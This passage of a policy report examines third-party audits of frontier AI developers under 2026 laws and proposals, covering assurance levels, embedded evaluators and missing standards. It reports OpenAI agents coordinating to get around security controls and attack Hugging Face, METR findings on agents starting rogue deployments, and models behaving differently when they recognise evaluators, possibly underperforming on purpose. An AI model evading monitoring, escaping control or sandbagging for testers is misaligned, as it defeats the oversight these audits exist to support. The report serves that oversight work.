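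But the bill does not require the developer to carry out the recommendations. A developer that refuses access or fails to respond faces fines of up to $1 million a day, but one that responds on time and declines to strengthen its safeguards might not be fined, unless the Under Secretary's regulations require it to strengthen them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when developers must take corrective action, but does not specify how strict those rules should be. The rules would matter more than anything in the bill itself when safeguards are inadequate but do not yet pose an imminent danger.

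The duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client, so if no applicant qualifies, the duty never begins. The scheme seems to be designed with this risk in mind, since it includes a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are.

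The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that was careless but honest would therefore risk little beyond its licence. Without some protection, few organizations would take the work, because one lawsuit over a pandemic could bankrupt them. But the credit-rating agencies that failed before 2008 also had legal protection.

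### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as it can, and within 72 hours at most. The Secretary does not have to act on the referral, and can act without one. Under section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The process begins with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order lasts no more than 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. If both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days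 left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making a fresh finding each time. It also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and, by default, new models trained largely on that model's outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by releasing a close copy. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Developers can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. Courts could not suspend a provisional order, but they could hear claims that the law is unconstitutional.

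The bill doesn't make clear how close a disaster must be before the Secretary can stop a model. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the harm to be far off. The Secretary could then stop a model soon after an IVO found that it could help an amateur make a pathogen. A court that gave "imminent" its everyday meaning might require signs that someone was about to use the model that way.

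The same section would be the only authority under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over restrictions imposed any other way.

### Whether federal law should displace state law

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, some state laws. Section 9 would forbid states to impose new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo third-party audits or report incidents. Rep. Trahan's office says the targets are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers, so ordinary negligence suits would appear to survive.

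*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone piece of the Great American AI Act, a longer draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June. The draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The July bill covers fewer subjects, but its preemption has no end date.

Tech Times reported that labour unions and consumer advocates revolted against the June draft and that House Democrats rejected it within hours (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

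Obernolte and the other sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, a common objection from companies to state regulation. Lawyers disagree about how much of a patchwork exists. Levi and colleagues say the Illinois law adds to one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because they are so similar and developers offer their models in all three states. For the risks covered here, the second view seems closer to the truth. The main difference between the laws is the Illinois audit, and a company that passes it will have done much of the work that the other two states require.

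Section 17 of the Illinois law offers another way to avoid duplication. A developer may follow federal requirements instead of the state's once the state agency has found them substantially equivalent or stricter, including on audits. The state therefore judges whether federal oversight is adequate, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override the state rules even if federal oversight were inadequate.

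California might also lose the power to enforce its safety plans before any federal plan replaced them, unless Congress changed the bill's timing. The preemption clause has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but the federal duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later. A developer's lawyers would argue that the state could no longer enforce the plans during that year. The state's lawyers could reply that the clause covers only "new" obligations and that SB 53 is already in force.

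### The White House accord

The accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed in September 2026 contains much less. The six companies made four commitments without dates. In early December they agreed on deadlines with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House published the deadlines on social media. By December 31, according to Stan's list, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

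The auditor may arrive a month before the company has standards to audit against, and the company will write those standards itself. The deadlines don't specify what the auditor may see, whether the auditor can report to the government, or what the public will learn. A company could meet its December deadline by signing a contract with a consultant for a small, confidential review.

The accord does have the advantage of applying now. If the six companies choose capable auditors and let them work, they could learn which records and tests an auditor needs well before Illinois requires its first audit. However, each company decides how demanding its audit under the accord is.

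### California's proposal to put evaluators inside companies

On December 7, 2026, California State Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the Assure Act, which would strengthen SB 53. The bill would also extend SB 53 to more companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026). *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), says the threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present level.

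The strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office (2026), in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, says the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to these companies. These evaluators could follow decisions as the company made them, whereas an annual auditor reconstructs them from records. Because the state would assign the evaluators, a developer could not choose a lenient one. The bill would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and again before release. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

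The bill responds to an attack in the summer of 2026 by OpenAI's agents on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), said that hundreds of agents had coordinated, got around security controls and compromised another company's infrastructure. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack, and that most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from voluntary disclosures. The bill would give developers 24 hours to report a loss of control, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

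The Illinois law has a similar weakness. It counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if the model causes death or bodily injury. An attack by runaway agents that hurt nobody would be reportable only on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer to avoid monitoring. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement.

On the same day, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which relies far more on prescriptive regulation. Mowshowitz says it would cap the share of computing power a developer devotes to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities advance. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Audits alone could not do this, because an auditor needs a limit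 to check.

### How much prescriptive regulation the measures contain

| Measure | What the government fixes in advance | What the developer chooses | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Topics of the framework, reporting deadlines, annual audit | Safeguards, danger thresholds, auditor | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Minimum content of the framework, reporting deadlines, audits, licences for IVOs | Safeguards above the minimum, auditor, choice of licensed IVO | For imminent catastrophic risk |
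| White House accord | Nothing binding | Internal standards, auditor, scope of the audit | None |
| Assure Act | Risk assessments before internal use and release, reporting deadlines, embedded evaluators | Much of its safety plan | Emergency orders to contain incidents |

These measures prescribe plans, deadlines, reports and examinations, sometimes in great detail, but none specifies which filter a developer must install or which virology papers it must leave out of its training data. They are mostly what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation, with a private auditor doing part of a government inspector's job.

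The 2026 measures support the case for using audits to supplement regulation better than the case for using them to replace it. In Illinois the audit helps enforce a legal duty, and under the FRONTIER Act a failed assessment can lead to a government order. Neither measure exempts a developer from other rules for passing an audit. The White House accord comes closest to replacing regulation with audits, and it is also the one with no agreed criteria, guaranteed access or penalty.

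### Support and opposition

Compulsory audits can win votes from both parties. The Illinois bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Members of Congress have disagreed more about whether states should lose their own powers in exchange for audits than about whether to audit developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic accepted outside auditors when they signed the accord, but hiring an auditor on one's own terms is a much smaller concession than accepting one from the state. Some staff at these companies and their competitors have gone further. Mowshowitz reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both AB 1 and SB 27, based on what he has heard of them, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and hoped Google would support them. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, liked AB 1 but worried about SB 27's caps on computing power.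 These are personal views and do not commit their employers. Newsweek reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, though he did not endorse a particular bill.

The campaign groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring AB 1. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is formally backing both AB 1 and SB 27. Mowshowitz also endorses both bills, but AB 1 more readily, assuming legislators will fix its technical faults.

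He expects opponents to call the bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. He answers that the serious restrictions apply only to the leading developers, which would be worse off. That is convincing for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google today, but less so for a smaller company whose annual spending is about to reach $100 million. That company would take on an embedded evaluator and the strictest duties all at once, with far less money to pay for them.

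## What auditors examine inside a frontier AI company

The laws and pledges of 2026 largely leave audit methods to the auditor. Brundage and colleagues published the fullest account of how an audit should work in January 2026, six months before Illinois enacted its audit requirement. Outside assessors have so far had less access than Brundage and colleagues call for.

### From the contract to the report

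An audit starts with a contract that fixes its scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four kinds of risk: misuse, such as a biological attack; behaviour the developer did not intend; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harms that arise from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. A single audit can cover only part of this if the report states what the auditor left out.

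If a developer claims that its filters stop an untrained person from getting help with a pathogen, the auditor has to break this claim into questions with checkable answers. Does the filter run on every product that uses the model? Did the developer test the version that customers have? Who decided that the results were good enough? The auditor should write down the questions and the standard for success before seeing any results, as scientists do when they pre-register a study, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results.

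The auditor then needs material on the models and the software around them, the company's computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways that partial access could mislead an auditor. A developer runs many versions of its models, and the auditor may have seen only the safest one. Engineers may loosen a filter a week after the test. A model that refuses a dangerous question in a chat may still help when other software gives it a long task step by step. A company can also protect its public product well but keep the model weights on a poorly secured server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without a filter. Hardware records help reveal undisclosed training runs, because those runs use computing power that the company's disclosed work doesn't account for.

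Next, the auditor repeats some of the developer's own tests, runs new ones, and tries to break the safeguards. Testing a version of the model with the safeguards removed helps show how much harm it could do if they failed. The developer should not watch these tests, or keep the questions and train on them. The auditor then interviews staff to check whether they follow the written procedures. The auditor may have to read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

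The company may correct factual errors in the draft and add evidence, but the auditor keeps a record of its objections. The final report gives the audit's scope, level of confidence, conclusions, reasoning and recommended repairs. The board gets the full report, regulators sometimes do too, and the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The conclusions apply only to a stated model version and safeguard settings, so the auditor has to reassess them if either changes materially.

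### Four levels of confidence

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), a scale of how much confidence the findings deserve. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can find | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | One system, mostly from the outside; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
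| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Part of the inner workings of key systems; logs, decision records and staff from several departments | Sloppy safety work; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models and their weights; any process or decision the auditor chooses | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
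| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes the company's word. At AAL-1, biologists could question the model for three weeks and report that they got no useful help with a pathogen, but they would have to trust the developer about which model its customers get and which versions its staff use. At AAL-2, they would confirm that customers get the model they tested, and read the record of the decision to release it. At AAL-3, they could inspect every internal version. Only AAL-4 would satisfy someone who suspected the developer of running a hidden copy with the filters off.

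Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers. Assessors can already work at that level, and even a short outside examination is better evidence than a company's report on itself. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, which might mean companies that in the past year had a model within three months of the best. The newest models carry the least understood risks, and AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors rely mainly on what they have seen themselves. The higher levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, but they thought that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

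A leading developer can easily afford an AAL-2 audit but may not have much legal reason to buy one, because the largest fine for a first violation of the Illinois law is roughly the price of the audit. An AAL-2 auditor also assumes that the company is not deceiving anyone. That assumption is reasonable for a careless company, but an AAL-2 report will not be very reassuring to someone who thinks developers would lie to win a race.

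### What developers have let assessors see

The industry proposes a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says they can complement a developer's internal safety work but not replace it. Assessors can provide extra staff, confirm the developer's results or try their own methods. They might rerun a test and find a scoring error, or notice that a biological weapons test actually measures ordinary knowledge of microbiology. An auditor at AAL-2 would do much the same. But Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to choose the methods and widen the inquiry when something looks wrong, whereas the Forum describes developers deciding when to bring assessors in and how deeply they should look. The Forum also warns that fully repeating a test may be impossible if it would expose company secrets.

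According to Brundage and colleagues, most assessments at the end of 2025 were one-off tests of a model, and few assessors looked at the organisation behind it. Governments had some of the better access. The British and American AI institutes tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. In a few of these collaborations, the institutes could read internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

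METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published some of the most detailed private assessments. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR read unredacted drafts and gathered more evidence in writing and in conversation. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

In a later review, METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the company's models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. A compliance audit could have missed the weaknesses in Anthropic's original argument.

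In the most ambitious exercise of early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how the companies use and monitor AI. Over one month, METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without anyone's knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down.

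No company had the right to veto the report, but each could leave silently at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. Companies could also redact any material they chose, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged that the missing material was very important to its conclusions.

None of these assessments is a full audit as Brundage and colleagues define it. Each covers one kind of danger, and none examines whether a developer's biological safeguards work.

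### Evaluators with a desk in the building

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay urging companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. These evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes the terms at Anthropic. Evaluators get about the same access as the company's own risk teams and may publish what they find. Anthropic can redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.

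Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators used to get a model shortly before its release, when much of the danger might already have passed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face much earlier in development, so no test of the final version could have caught the attack. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a commercial or at least institutional interest in getting more access, but its argument about timing is hard to dispute.

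By October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to check four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developer, that tough tests do not lead them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

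Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. The agreement may therefore make it hardest for Apollo to use its best sources, such as an employee who mentions that managers rushed a safety test.

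Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI did this but says it falls short of the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. METR's first assessment at OpenAI, for example, covers a single training run, although that run is the company's largest of its type. He also thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract research for OpenAI.

The first results from Anthropic show how much redaction can limit what an auditor publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed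 to disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions and to list, in general terms, what it could not discuss.

Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since an auditor who published a developer's pathogen tests in full would help attackers. Anthropic cited commercial secrecy here, which is a weaker reason to redact, though information that speeds up rival developers could also make the race between them more dangerous. Whatever the reason for redacting, the public has to take METR's reading of the evidence largely on trust.

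### Friends in the office

Critics doubt that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will deserve this trust. Chiodo expects them to go to the Friday drinks, make friends and find it harder to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was already too close to the company before it moved in. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

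Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the officials that bank regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. This objection concerns power more than friendship, so it would apply even to an evaluator who disliked everyone at the company. California's AB 1 would partly address the problem by having the state assign the evaluators.

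METR's own account of its four-company report partly supports the critics. METR says its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgment calls, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, although customers or regulators might have found them very useful.

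METR stands by its conclusions. It told its readers about these compromises, which a fully captured assessor would have had little reason to do. Its May review also shows that it will contradict a company in public. Donations fund METR, although companies give it free access to their models. It has a conflict-of-interest policy. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

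Brundage and colleagues suggest more safeguards, such as a public register of auditors' ties and a waiting period for people who move between a developer and its auditor. At AAL-3 they want several auditors at each company and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. These measures would probably help more than keeping auditors out of the building, which would prevent the conversations that Chiodo considers essential.

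### Models that recognise the tester

Even an independent auditor can get misleading answers from the model. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study with Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, on whether models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be.

The researchers used 280 real or invented user identities, divided equally into four groups: well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers; unknown people at the same employers; celebrities from other fields; and ordinary Americans. They put each identity into the email address and the stored notes that Anthropic's coding tool shows to the model. They gave the model the same tasks under every identity. It had to predict its own behaviour in a moral dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful request.

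The average effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten than it did with ordinary users. It refused borderline requests about as often with both groups. But some individuals made a much larger difference. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, its confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat such a request as suspicious when the user was the linguist Emily Bender.

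Other models do this too. Zhong and colleagues tested 24 models from six families, and 22 reported lower confidence to Askell than to ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16 models.

The older Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its written reasoning. Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so less than 2% of the time, yet their behaviour still changed with the user's identity. An auditor looking in the reasoning for signs that a model has recognised the user would usually find none.

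Zhong and colleagues say the behaviour is not obviously harmful so far. They worry that tests with invented names and companies could miss what a model does with real people, and that a future model might deliberately underperform for an evaluator it recognises. For audits of biological safeguards, the results on suspicion matter most. A famous safety researcher might get more or less help with a borderline question than a stranger would, and either way the auditor would misjudge what an attacker could get. Sending an unknown auditor would reduce the problem but not remove it, because the model's answers also shifted slightly for unknown people with the same employers.

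Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. An embedded evaluator could do this by reading records of everyday use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, told Krywko that such samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems, and that researchers do not yet know how to solve this one.

### Too many models, too few auditors

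Models also change faster than auditors can report on them. METR's review of Anthropic's February report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, came out in May. By August, Zhong and colleagues were testing Opus 4.8. A yearly audit like the one Illinois requires could easily describe a model that most customers no longer use.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors can check some things less often than others. A company's safety culture and chain of command change slowly, so an auditor can study them once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and software should monitor continuously for smaller changes, such as a loosened filter. METR already assumes its findings will go out of date. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months of its spring report, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise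 in late 2026.

More frequent checks need more auditors, and the Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. Chiodo wants an audit team to match the development team role for role, since nobody can audit a job they do not understand. A team of six cannot do that at a company of Anthropic's size. METR has worked with four of the six companies that signed the White House accord, so it can compare them, but any blind spot it has will affect its view of most of the industry.

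AI companies also recruit from the same small group of experts. Singer and colleagues note that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who contributed to their report on California's law, has since moved to Anthropic, as Ball has to OpenAI. Many other experts own shares in the companies they would audit.

Brundage and colleagues would fill the gap by combining large accounting or consulting firms with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, and by training academics, including graduate students, to work on audits part-time. Recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical jobs in an audit but not lead it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The money could train many auditors, but much of it would come from a company they are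 supposed to examine.

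## What auditors measure against: the missing standards

More auditors with better access will not help much if nobody has decided what counts as safe. The Center for Democracy and Technology says there is little agreement even on the key risks from AI and how they might arise.

Opponents of the Illinois law raised this problem before it passed. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, complained that nothing in an early draft would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then clarified who could serve as an auditor, but TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. TechNet is right that the standards are missing, although the Illinois auditor mostly checks whether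 a developer followed its own plan. That check takes little subjective judgment if the plan is precise, but the developer decides how precise to make it.

### How a weak plan passes

Alder, an invented company, promises in its frontier AI framework to run a trial before every release. Fifty volunteers without biology training plan an experiment on a pathogen with the model's help, and another fifty do it with only a search engine. If the group using the model gets at least 20% more of the steps right, Alder must install a stronger filter before release. The trial shows a gain of 25%, and Alder's engineers finish the filter eleven days after the launch.

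Birch promises only to "consider biological risks and apply appropriate safeguards". Its model improves the volunteers' results by 60%. Three managers discuss this for half an hour, record that the existing filter is appropriate, and release the model.

An honest auditor with full access would have to report a material deviation at Alder and substantial compliance at Birch, even though Birch's model is more dangerous. Alder, which could face a fine of up to $1 million in Illinois, now has a reason to make its next framework as vague as Birch's.

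The Illinois law offers some protection against this. Its text requires the framework to describe how the developer defines the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, and how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Birch would therefore have to name a threshold, but it could choose a gain of 90%, and the auditor would have no clear ground for objecting. Because Birch must publish its framework, journalists and customers could at least compare its 90% with Alder's 20%.

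If the minimum requirements under the FRONTIER Act included a trial and a fixed threshold, Birch could no longer pass. Such a requirement would also be the kind of prescriptive rule that advocates of audits hoped to avoid.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act's adequacy assessment uses a benchmark that the developer does not write. As Rep. Trahan's office summarises it, safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

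An invented calculation shows what the independent verification organization (IVO) doing the assessment would need to know. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year, and the only catastrophe it could cause is a pandemic as costly as COVID-19, which Weil puts at $16 trillion for the United States. If *p* is the chance per year that the model causes such a pandemic, the benefits outweigh the risk when

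*p* × $16 trillion < $20 billion, or *p* < 1 in 800.

The IVO would have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 500, which fails, from a chance of 1 in 1,000, which passes. Experience cannot settle this, because it would take about 2,400 years of use without such a pandemic to show with 95% confidence, from the record alone, that the yearly chance is below 1 in 800.

The IVO could instead estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how often the model would give them help they could not get elsewhere, and how often they would then succeed. Trials like Alder's and attacks on the filter provide evidence about the model's help, but almost none about how many people want to start a pandemic. A tenfold error in that number could easily reverse the verdict.

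The model's benefits are also uncertain because the bill doesn't specify what to compare them with. If customers could switch to a rival's model that is nearly as good, the extra benefit might be only $1 billion, and the highest acceptable chance would fall to 1 in 16,000.

Read literally, the benchmark also lets developers skip cheap precautions. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $16 billion a year, so the model passes. A $50 million filter might halve the chance and cut the expected loss by $8 billion a year, but the benchmark would not require it. A very profitable model could also pass with worse safeguards than a less profitable one would need.

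The benchmark is still enough to decide some cases. If a model gives amateurs no more help than a search engine does, its biological risk is close to zero, partly because the bill does not count publicly available help. For most other models, the verdict will depend on the IVO's assumptions. Because IVOs would propose their own tests, two could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill could reduce this problem because it directs the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for assessments. These could make IVOs use common estimates of the number of attackers, publish the reasoning behind them, and check whether a cheap extra safeguard is available.

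### Auditing standards that nobody has written

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The FRONTIER Act uses a similar phrase for its compliance audit. In American finance, generally accepted auditing standards are an established set of rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and staying independent. A separate set of accounting principles governs how a company presents its figures.

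Frontier AI auditors could borrow much of the first set. Like accountants, they can sample records, document their reasoning and avoid conflicts of interest. But AI has no equivalent of the accounting principles, and an auditor would need one to decide whether Birch's filter is good enough.

The accountants' professional standards might still help with vague frameworks. When American accountants examine claims outside the financial statements, these standards require criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is hardly measurable, so an accounting firm that took the requirement seriously might refuse to audit Birch until Birch wrote something more definite. But the Illinois auditor doesn't have to be an accountant, so Birch could look for someone less strict.

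EY's *AI assessments*, a policy paper from one of the largest accounting firms, stresses the value of recognised standards or criteria. EY would gain from a larger market for assessments, but people with less of a financial stake agree. Princeton CITP reports that experts at a workshop organised by Stanford, MIT and Princeton asked for standardised evaluation practices and better terminology. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls existing work on AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc.

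### The standards on offer

Several existing documents could supply part of what is missing.

| Standard | What an auditor can check | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Whether the company assigns responsibility for risks, identifies them, measures them and acts on them | How much risk to accept |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Whether the company has a working management system for AI, with policies, risk assessments and internal audits | The level of safety that the system should achieve |
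| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (2025) | Whether the developer tests for biological, cyber, manipulation and loss-of-control risks, and follows its own risk levels | Where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, subject to the regulator's view |
| AIUC-1 (2025) | Whether an AI agent sold to businesses withstands repeated technical tests, and whether its provider has the required controls | Most of what happens inside the company that trained the underlying model |

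The first of these comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls it the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk. It is voluntary, and NIST deliberately did not prescribe how much risk a company should tolerate, so Birch could follow every step and still settle on 90%.

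Independent bodies already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate is evidence that a company manages AI in an organised way, but the standard applies to organisations of every kind and contains no test of whether a model gives users help with pathogens.

AIUC-1 comes from the insurer of AI agents that Kvist, Dattani and Wang founded. It requires technical tests at least every three months, so it covers results as well as procedures. A business that wants to know whether a customer-service agent leaks data would learn more from AIUC-1 than from the NIST framework. But AIUC-1 would not show whether a frontier developer guards its model weights or tests the models its own staff use.

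The EU Code of Practice fits frontier developers best. A developer that signs must define levels of risk, tie them to measurable capabilities where it can, and justify the level it accepts. The developer still largely sets the standard it is measured against, but the European Commission can challenge a poor justification, which a private auditor in Illinois has no duty to do. The European think tank interface argued that the code could lead to robust external evaluations, and that governments should fund more assessors to carry them out.

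Most of these documents concentrate on procedures. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype that is meant to cover results as well. It includes interview questions for each person responsible for a system, and a rubric that grades the process at every stage and the quality of the outcome. For something similar to work for frontier models, experts would still need to agree on what a good outcome is for biological risk.

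Official work on audit standards continued in 2026. NIST was updating its framework. California's SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups on standards and procedures for IVOs, and a new Virginia law directs a legislative commission to recommend how to license them. SB 813 takes effect a year before the first Illinois audits, so California's groups could produce something useful in time if they move quickly.

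### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary, but the law sets no pass mark for the audit.

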